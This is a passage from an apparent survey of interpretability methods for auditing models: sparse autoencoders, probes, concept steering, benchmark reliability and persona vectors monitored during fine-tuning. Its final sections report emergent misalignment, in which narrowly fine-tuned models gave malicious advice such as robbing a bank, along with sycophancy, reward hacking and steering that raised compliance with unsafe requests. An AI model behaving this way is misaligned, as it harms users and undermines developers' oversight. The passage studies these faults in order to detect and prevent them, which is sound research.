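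Names found this way are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The name "stop" fits every example, and an automatic scoring method rated it highly. But the name also covers "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. The name has good recall (it covers the cases where the feature is active) but poor precision (it also covers many where the feature isn't). The problem gets worse in larger autoencoders because their features are more specific.

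One remedy is to shorten the examples. Gao and colleagues take a text that activates the feature, cut words from the beginning as long as the feature stays active, and then check which remaining words they can replace with a blank. This leaves a pattern such as "don't stop", which a program can search for in new text to measure precision and recall. The method works for features tied to particular wordings but not for more abstract ones.

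Another approach is to let people test their own guesses. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool built for a news article classifier, with a page for each feature. The page for a feature about sports statistics shows snippets that activate it, and the user can type in a new sentence to see whether the feature responds. A user who suspects that the feature responds to any number could try a sentence about share prices.

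It also helps to start from a concept and search for the feature that matches it. Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled datasets, on topics such as sentiment and the language of a text, and found the single feature that best predicted the label in each. An auditor with a few hundred examples of flattery could search a set of features in the same way instead of reading thousands of descriptions. The search returns a best match even when no good one exists, so the auditor also needs to check the match's score. Testing how far the features themselves can be trusted requires separate experiments.

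### Features in image generators

Language models process text token by token, so it is fairly clear which activations to give the autoencoder. Diffusion models repeat their computation at every denoising step, and each step produces an activation vector for every position in the image, so researchers have to decide which steps and positions to use.

*Revelio* (2024) describes Top-K autoencoders for activations from different layers, denoising steps and model designs. It combines the activations from all positions in an image into one vector, which simplifies training but discards information about where things are in the image. *TIDE* (2025) extends the approach to image generators that use a transformer instead of a U-Net.

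*Concept Steerers* (2025) leaves the image network unchanged and applies a Top-K autoencoder to the text encoder's output for the prompt. To steer, the user encodes a word for the concept, multiplies the resulting features by a chosen strength, decodes them and adds the result to that output. One trained autoencoder works for many concepts, and in sample pictures the method removed nudity and left most of the scene unchanged. But it can reveal only what the prompt contains. If the prompt says "a doctor" and the image network makes the doctor a man, the prompt's features may show nothing unusual.

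An auditor who already suspects a specific problem can look for the features behind it without naming every feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the features behind the gender, age or race of generated faces. They trained a small classifier to predict the attribute from the features, then scored each feature's contribution to the prediction. The score is the difference between the feature's actual value and a baseline value, multiplied by the classifier's average sensitivity to the feature along the path between them. They added up the scores over many generated pictures, kept the highest-scoring features, and scaled them up or down to change the output.

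A high score shows only that the classifier uses the feature, so Shi and colleagues still had to scale the feature and look at the resulting images to learn whether the generator relies on it.

### Probes and the difference of means

A direction is usually enough for a single known concept, but a probe and the difference of means often give different directions. A made-up example with two neurons shows why.

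Suppose a face generator's activations depend on smiling and on brightness. Smiling adds (2, 0), and each step in brightness adds (1, 1):

| | Not smiling | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Medium | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bright | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The averages of the two columns are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is what smiling adds. However, this direction is a poor detector of smiles because its output depends only on the first number, which is 1 both for a bright face without a smile and for a dark face with one.

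A probe does better with (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. Every unsmiling face now scores 0 and every smiling face scores 2, whatever the brightness. The second neuron has nothing to do with smiling, but without it the probe could not cancel the brightness.

The ranking reverses when the vectors are used for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the medium unsmiling face gives (2, 0), the same face with a smile. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (1, −1), a face that smiles but is also darker. Adding (1, −1) to an already dark face gives (0, −2), which is darker than anything in the data, so the generator's output can't be predicted.

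Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a similar picture to explain a result with the Llama 2 models. From statements about which country a city is in, they computed directions for "true" in two ways, with a difference of means and with a probe. They then had the models label statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false, and added each direction to the activations for the false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the probe 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. The probe was better at making true statements look false in that model, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.89 for the difference of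 means.

The comparison is a little unfair to probes. Marks and Tegmark made each step just long enough for the corresponding probe to score the average false statement like the average true one. In the example, the probe's step, (1, −1), is shorter than the other, (2, 0). Under this rule the probe's step can never be longer than the other, so part of its weaker effect may come from taking a shorter step.

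The same experiment also shows that a direction can strongly affect a model's output even when its label is wrong. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from the difference of means between likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth. It was bad at detecting true statements, sometimes worse than chance, yet it scored 0.70 at making the smaller model accept false ones. The reason may be that true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text.

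Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, remove the problem of unequal pushes. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences and compared directions at the same amount of change. They also tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes, using

*w* = (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹ *v*,

where *v* is the difference of means, *Σ* is the covariance within the two groups and *I* is the identity matrix. A very large *λ* makes *w* point the same way as *v*. A small *λ* makes it avoid directions in which the examples of one group vary a lot, as the probe avoided brightness. In the face example, *λ* near zero gives the direction (1, −1). Setting *λ* to the average variance within the groups, which is 2/3, gives (2, −1), halfway to a compromise.

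The test covered three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The detection figures give the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The steering figures are relative to the difference of means.

| | Best probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering, truthfulness | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering, positive sentiment | 99–111% | 100% |

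For truthfulness, the split is as clear as in the example. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect. That gain shrank in one model and vanished in the other two when Sadeghi and Becker found and tested the directions on the same kind of text. It is safest to compute both directions, use the probe to detect the concept and the difference of means to change it, and measure how well each works.

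### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether somebody can still train the model and whether the auditor can name the suspected fault. An auditor with no suspicion needs a sparse autoencoder, because the other methods can find only concepts listed in advance. The unnamed part of a bottleneck is a partial exception. Kulkarni and colleagues found earrings and sunglasses in theirs, but only by examining it afterwards.

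Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes some of a sparse autoencoder's features, freezes the rest, and trains a concept bottleneck alongside them using labels from CLIP. The user gets both the discovered features and any concepts they choose.

The property in the last column of the table affects how much a unit can explain. If the output has to pass through a unit, the unit's value at least reaches the part of the model that draws the picture or writes the text. A probe only reads the activations, so the model would produce the same output if the probe had never been trained.

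| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Can unforeseen concepts appear? | Must the output pass through the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bottleneck | Labels for all or some of the training data | Training the whole model | Only in the unnamed part | Yes, but the unnamed part offers a way around it |
| CB-AE | From a classifier or CLIP | 29.5 V100-hours for one diffusion model | Only in the unnamed part | Yes while it is in place, with the same way around it |
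| Concept controller | From a classifier or CLIP | 8.3 V100-hours for the same model | No | No |
| Probe or difference of means | Examples with and without each concept | One run of the model over the examples and a short calculation | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but somebody has to name the features | Far less than training the model, though large ones need billions of tokens | Yes | No, unless the reconstruction replaces the activations, which harms the output |

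## Testing whether a concept unit means what its label says

A concept unit gets its label from the examples used to find it or from the inputs that activate it most. The label is therefore a guess, and a good accuracy score alone doesn't confirm it. The unit may respond to something that usually accompanies the concept, carry other information too, or fit its label only some of the time.

### Probes that read the concept's companions

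Most photographs of horses also show grass, so a probe can do well at detecting horses by detecting grass. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured this problem in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

They then trained a misaligned probe for each object without showing it the object. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on pictures without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for horse pictures. The misaligned probe learned to separate these false positives from other pictures without horses. Over all 148 objects, the misaligned probes averaged 74% accuracy on test sets with the real object, where they should have done badly. The ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%. The directions of the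 two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet".

These figures may overstate the problem, because the misaligned probe was trained on pictures that the ordinary probe selected. It could therefore pick up anything the ordinary probe had learned, including real parts of the object. For example, a truck mistaken for a car has wheels and a windscreen, as a car does.

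In a separate run, the researchers tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, and the results were even worse. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means. Some of the drop may be because the edited pictures look unnatural. Probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, but they were poor detectors to begin with.

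The difference of means needs particular care because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, and adding the resulting direction to a generator's activations may add grass along with the horse. Choosing examples so that grass is equally common in both groups cancels it out.

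The directions partly captured the concepts they were named after. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the classifier's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for an irrelevant direction.

### Leakage

Concept information can leak into the unnamed part of a bottleneck, as probably happened in the Llama model trained without adversarial training. The named unit can also carry information that its label doesn't cover. Suppose the layer outputs 0.93 for every smiling young face and 0.97 for every smiling old one. It detects smiling with perfect accuracy, but the later part of the generator can use the second decimal as a signal of age. If a user sets the value to 1, the face may look older as well as smile.

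To check the unnamed part, an auditor can take a smiling face and an unsmiling one, set "smiling" to the same value in both, and swap their unnamed parts. If the smile moves with the unnamed part, information about smiling has leaked into that part. To check the named unit, the auditor can take only smiling faces and try to predict age from the unit's value. If the prediction succeeds, the auditor should switch the unit and measure every other available concept before and after, to see whether the generator uses the leaked information.

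RAVEL, a test for language models, measures the intended and unintended effects of editing a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a sentence about Paris. The tester replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5, so the two parts are more informative when reported separately.

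### Features that change, split or absorb one another

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only about 30% of features recurred between runs. To count recurring features, researchers typically pair each feature in one run with one in the other and require a minimum cosine similarity, such as the 0.7 used in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). An auditor who finds no feature for flattery in one run might therefore find one in another run.

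The features that recur across runs seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features have little effect and mostly respond to rare spellings or wordings. But as a group they can describe the same part of the activation space in every run, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

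Two features can also point in similar directions without having the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares how ablating each feature in a matched pair changes the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is not yet known whether a matched feature would also receive the same name in both runs.

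Features can also split. A small autoencoder may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has a feature for each breed. Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction. The autoencoder could use a feature for each, but training rewards it for using fewer features, so it may build the "dog" direction into its poodle feature. The dog feature then responds to every dog except poodles. Its label looks right because everything that activates it is a dog, but ablating it doesn't change how the model represents poodles.

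To find such gaps, the auditor needs to examine labelled examples of the concept on which the feature stays inactive. A large gain in accuracy from combining features is another sign of a gap. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, the best single feature classified concepts with 72.1% accuracy, and the best five together reached 84.9%.

### Trained features against random ones

To test whether autoencoders recover the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions,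 nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%.

The artificial directions overlap more than random directions in a real model would, because they have only 100 dimensions, while the layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, have 2,304. But the weakness with rare features is serious for auditing, since a hidden trigger is likely to be rare in ordinary text.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random:

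- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random direction, and training only decides when it activates.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when a feature activates, and training sets its direction and activation threshold.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

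The table shows results for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Accuracy with one feature | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two models and three seeds, trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. In their summary, they compare the trained autoencoder with the frozen decoder on classification but with the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL, and no single baseline matches it in every column.

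The soft-frozen decoder also isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can do much better than chance.

In the other two layers tested, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL, about what an edit that does nothing would get. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the features.

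Still, the frozen decoder, with its random directions, reached 69% accuracy on classification, where guessing gives 50%. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so a score means little without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods but don't reject autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines with every new design and reporting its gap from them on each measure.

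Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, instead randomized the weights of the language model itself. Autoencoders trained on these random models produced features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores for both kinds of model in many settings and across a wide range of model sizes. One likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a feature can respond to "dog" although the network has learned nothing about dogs. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic labelling procedure.

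### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Two of its tests are especially relevant to debugging. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as data where every doctor is male. It then ablates the features most closely tied to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) ablates the features tied to one class and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for related classes.

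Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder. With 50 features ablated, TPP scores averaged 0.094, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Scores from sae-probes, a classification test that uses 113 datasets, varied much less. With five features, they averaged 0.800, and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008.

Next, Chanin tested copies of autoencoders saved during training. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued, even though the autoencoders got better at reconstructing the activations. The last experiment tested 35 trained autoencoders and one constructed to be perfect on artificial data with known features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features ablated, the correlation between SCR scores and how well the autoencoders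 had recovered the true directions was −0.64. For TPP at its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03.

Chanin advises against using either test. Sae-probes was the most reliable alternative, but even it had trouble separating variants of the same design.

The noise also makes the comparison with random baselines harder to interpret. For the classification test that Korznikov and colleagues used, Chanin found that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguished from noise. The gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder in the table above is 0.029. If the noise was similar in both studies, a single run of each could not have shown that the trained features were better, even if they were.

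### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write each feature's label from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. They tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not. Another language model had to tell the two groups apart using only the label.

A label can score well on this test without fitting most of what the feature does. Suppose it fits only the 25 strongest of the 50 activating texts. The language model correctly classifies those 25 and all 50 inactive texts, for a score of 75%. Choosing inactive texts at random also makes the test easier, because few of them resemble the concept. For the "don't stop" feature described earlier, a random text would rarely mention a bus stop.

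A better test uses examples from the whole range of activation strengths, reports accuracy separately for strong, medium and weak ones, and includes near misses such as "bus stop". If the label fits only strong activations, the auditor can still use the feature as a detector by ignoring weak ones. Ablating the feature is riskier because it also removes the weak activations, which nobody has explained.

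### Faults the user does not suspect

A unit can pass all these tests and still be useless for finding a fault that nobody thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on a planted signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The hospital tag, for example, appeared on every training X-ray of the hand of a child before puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

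The researchers tested heat maps of important pixels, rankings of influential training examples, and a concept method called TCAV. For a chosen concept, TCAV measures how often a small step along the concept's direction raises the score of a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable.

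They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
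| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had TCAV explanations and had been warned about possible spurious signals rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations made people slightly more doubtful, but their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale.

These numbers don't transfer directly to generative models, and the study did not include sparse autoencoders. The limitation of a fixed list of concepts still applies, though. A sparse autoencoder might have a feature for the hospital tag, but somebody would still have to notice it among thousands and realise it was a problem. Generators have the advantage that their faults can be visible in the output. Anyone can see that adding glasses makes a face look older, whereas a classifier returns only a label.

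The heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it, so auditors should also try a method on a sound model if they have one. The negative result on unknown signals is not settled, however. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown spurious links.

### Testing a single unit

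A sound test of a unit combines held-out examples in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately, an intervention at several strengths, and random units of equal size as a control. In a hypothetical example, an auditor has a probe for eyeglasses in a face generator and suspects that it also responds to age, because most people with glasses in the training photographs are old.

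The auditor collects 100 held-out faces for each combination of age and glasses and counts how often the probe detects glasses.

| Faces | Probe detects glasses |
|---|---|
| Old, with glasses | 96 of 100 |
| Young, with glasses | 58 of 100 |
| Old, without glasses | 41 of 100 |
| Young, without glasses | 3 of 100 |

The probe is right for 310 of the 400 faces, or 77.5%. It would score 93% on a test set where half the people wore glasses, 90% of the wearers were old and 90% of the others were young. So the auditor's suspicion was justified. To correct the problem, the auditor computes a new difference of means from other faces, with equal numbers of each combination of age and glasses.

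The auditor then adds the new direction, at increasing strengths, to 200 young faces without glasses. People who don't know how each picture was made judge whether it shows glasses and whether the person looks older than in the original. The auditor repeats the procedure with 20 random directions, scaled so that each step has the same length.

| Strength | Glasses, new direction | Glasses, random directions | Older, new direction | Older, random directions |
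|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 41% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| 4 | 78% | 9% | 35% | 31% |

Glasses appear more often with each step, while the random directions rarely produce any. A direction with no special effect on glasses would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all 20 random ones. The faces age hardly more than with random directions, so the link with age is nearly gone. At strength 4, even random directions make many faces look older, which suggests that steps of this size damage the picture in general. The auditor should therefore stay at strength 3 or below.

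Many purely random directions barely affect the output, which makes them a weak control. A stricter test draws them from the spread of the model's real activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their frozen decoder. The control should also match how the auditor chose the unit. If a sparse autoencoder feature was the best match among 10,000, the auditor should compare it with the best match among 10,000 random ones and use fresh examples for the final test of both.

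## Watching internal features while a language model is fine-tuned

Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base language model. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant or teach it a particular task, but can also teach it things nobody intended. Most language models have no concept bottleneck, so developers can't plot accuracy curves for named concepts. They can instead take a concept unit from the starting model and measure it on the same text in every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Researchers have done this with directions and sparse autoencoder features.

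### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, with traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and hallucination (making up facts). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract such a vector:

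1. The model answers a set of questions under instructions that bring out the trait, and again under instructions that suppress it.
2. Another language model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. The researchers discard replies that score too low on either.
3. They compute the difference of means between the two groups of remaining replies, using each reply's average activation at one layer.

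Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction, which gave 100 replies per persona.

To monitor fine-tuning, a developer runs the same prompts through the starting model and a later checkpoint *t*, and calculates how far the average activation has moved along the vector *v*:

shift = (average *h* at *t* − average *h* at the start)·*v* / ‖*v*‖.

Barez and colleagues report that both intended and unintended changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with this shift. The shift is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model acquired exactly the trait the vector is named for. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" developed in parallel during pretraining, so a model that has only become rude might also shift along the "evil" vector.

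Developers can also use the vector before fine-tuning, by running the training examples through the starting model and projecting the activations onto *v*. High values flag data likely to induce the trait, and Barez and colleagues report that this works for whole datasets and for single examples. It makes sense to compare each training answer with the model's own answer to the same question, because otherwise a faultless answer to a question about a murder could get a high score for "evil".

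### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to limit the shift, a method they call preventative steering. The developer adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding a flattery vector can help prevent flattery because the vector produces part of the change that the weights would otherwise have to learn.

As a simplified example, suppose the model would fit the training data best if its activations moved 3 units along the "sycophancy" direction. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce all 3 units. If the developer adds a steering vector of 2 units during training, the weights need to produce only 1, and only that 1 remains when the developer removes the vector.

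Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, measured how much steering during training interferes with learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations whenever it wrote a reply reduced hallucination equally but left accuracy at only 37%.

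Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held steady with steering during training but fell with steering afterwards. Preventative steering also hardly affected MMLU when Chen and Arditi fine-tuned on harmless medical data. A loss of 14 percentage points is considerable in a run meant to teach facts, though they describe the side effects as minor.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), who were not part of the original team, later tested the method on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that induces sycophancy or hallucination, which brought the trait score to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with increasing amounts of steering. The table shows the trait score at the strongest setting, and how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, got a harmful answer.

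| Trait and model | Trait score, steered (%) | Harmful requests succeeding, unsteered (%) | Harmful requests succeeding, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
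| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Tang and colleagues confirmed that the method preserves general knowledge. When they changed the steering strength, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. But they only partly suppressed the traits, whereas Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, possibly because Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and Tang and colleagues at only one.

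The "hallucination" vector affected refusals more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had damaged the models' refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. Steering can also have harmful side effects. When the largest model was steered against sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, though its HarmBench result didn't change. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, such as the rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, may be noise.

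### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for an explanation in the model's activations.

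The researchers first reproduced the fault with other data by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers measured the fault by counting malicious, illegal or unethical replies to 44 prompts. Models trained on correct advice did not develop the fault.

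They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model. They ran the 44 prompts through both versions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they searched for the strongest steering that kept incoherent replies to 10% or less, and they ended up with ten features.

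The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others were active on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the misalignment depends on the feature.

Another experiment suggests why narrow training has such a broad effect. Wang and colleagues strengthened the feature in the model before fine-tuning and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every dataset of wrong advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore fit the wrong answers partly by strengthening a character the model learned in pretraining, which also behaves badly in other contexts.

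The change in prediction error can also screen data. Wang and colleagues used it to separate wrong advice from correct advice. Their method scored 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000, on a scale where 1 means every wrong example ranks above every correct one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn obtained similar results with four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

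*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also supports the idea that the persona comes first. It describes a set of persona directions that were extracted before any misaligned model existed and tested against random sets of the same size. Because they were extracted that early, the directions cannot merely describe what fine-tuning had done to a misaligned model.

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with little training. They took the model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps. They did not need the feature for this repair, because they only trained on correct data.

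The repair was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above the original level. The health data seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing what the model had learned about code.

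### Whether the feature gives an early warning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples to see how much incorrect data causes misalignment. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

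The feature was clearly more sensitive than the test. But the researchers trained a separate model on each mixture and measured it after training, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises before the behaviour changes within a single run. When they followed the feature over time, during the repair, it fell roughly in step with the misalignment score.

A more direct behavioral test might also have detected the fault early. On the code mixtures, the rate of security holes in the code the model wrote rose above normal before broader kinds of misbehavior appeared. Developers who fine-tune a model on code should therefore compare any internal warning with a simple check of the code the model writes.

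Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. For example, a small network trained on modular arithmetic succeeds only on its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The mechanism for the general solution grows steadily before this jump, but researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network. A stronger test would be to choose a feature and a threshold, predict which runs will go wrong, and then let the runs finish to check the predictions.

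Less is known about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards the better ones. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers and again got emergent misalignment, though it took many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning. o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after the training it mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often in that reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona. Reading the reasoning is therefore another way to look for misalignment.

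Barez and colleagues also describe 2026 work on predicting reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to get a high reward without doing the task properly. The prediction used the reward model's uncertainty, how far the model had drifted and how varied its output was. It scored 0.82 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. None of these signals is a concept unit, so a feature-based warning should have to outperform them.

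### Directions that move as the weights change

A fixed direction is useful only as long as the model keeps representing the concept in roughly the same way. To measure how long that lasts, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They could first extract a working vector after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished chat model.

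An old vector that can still steer the model may not measure its shifts accurately. If the cosine between the old "evil" vector and the model's current "evil" direction is 0.3, a shift of 5 units along the current direction measures only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units along the old one. A developer could easily mistake this for a small shift.

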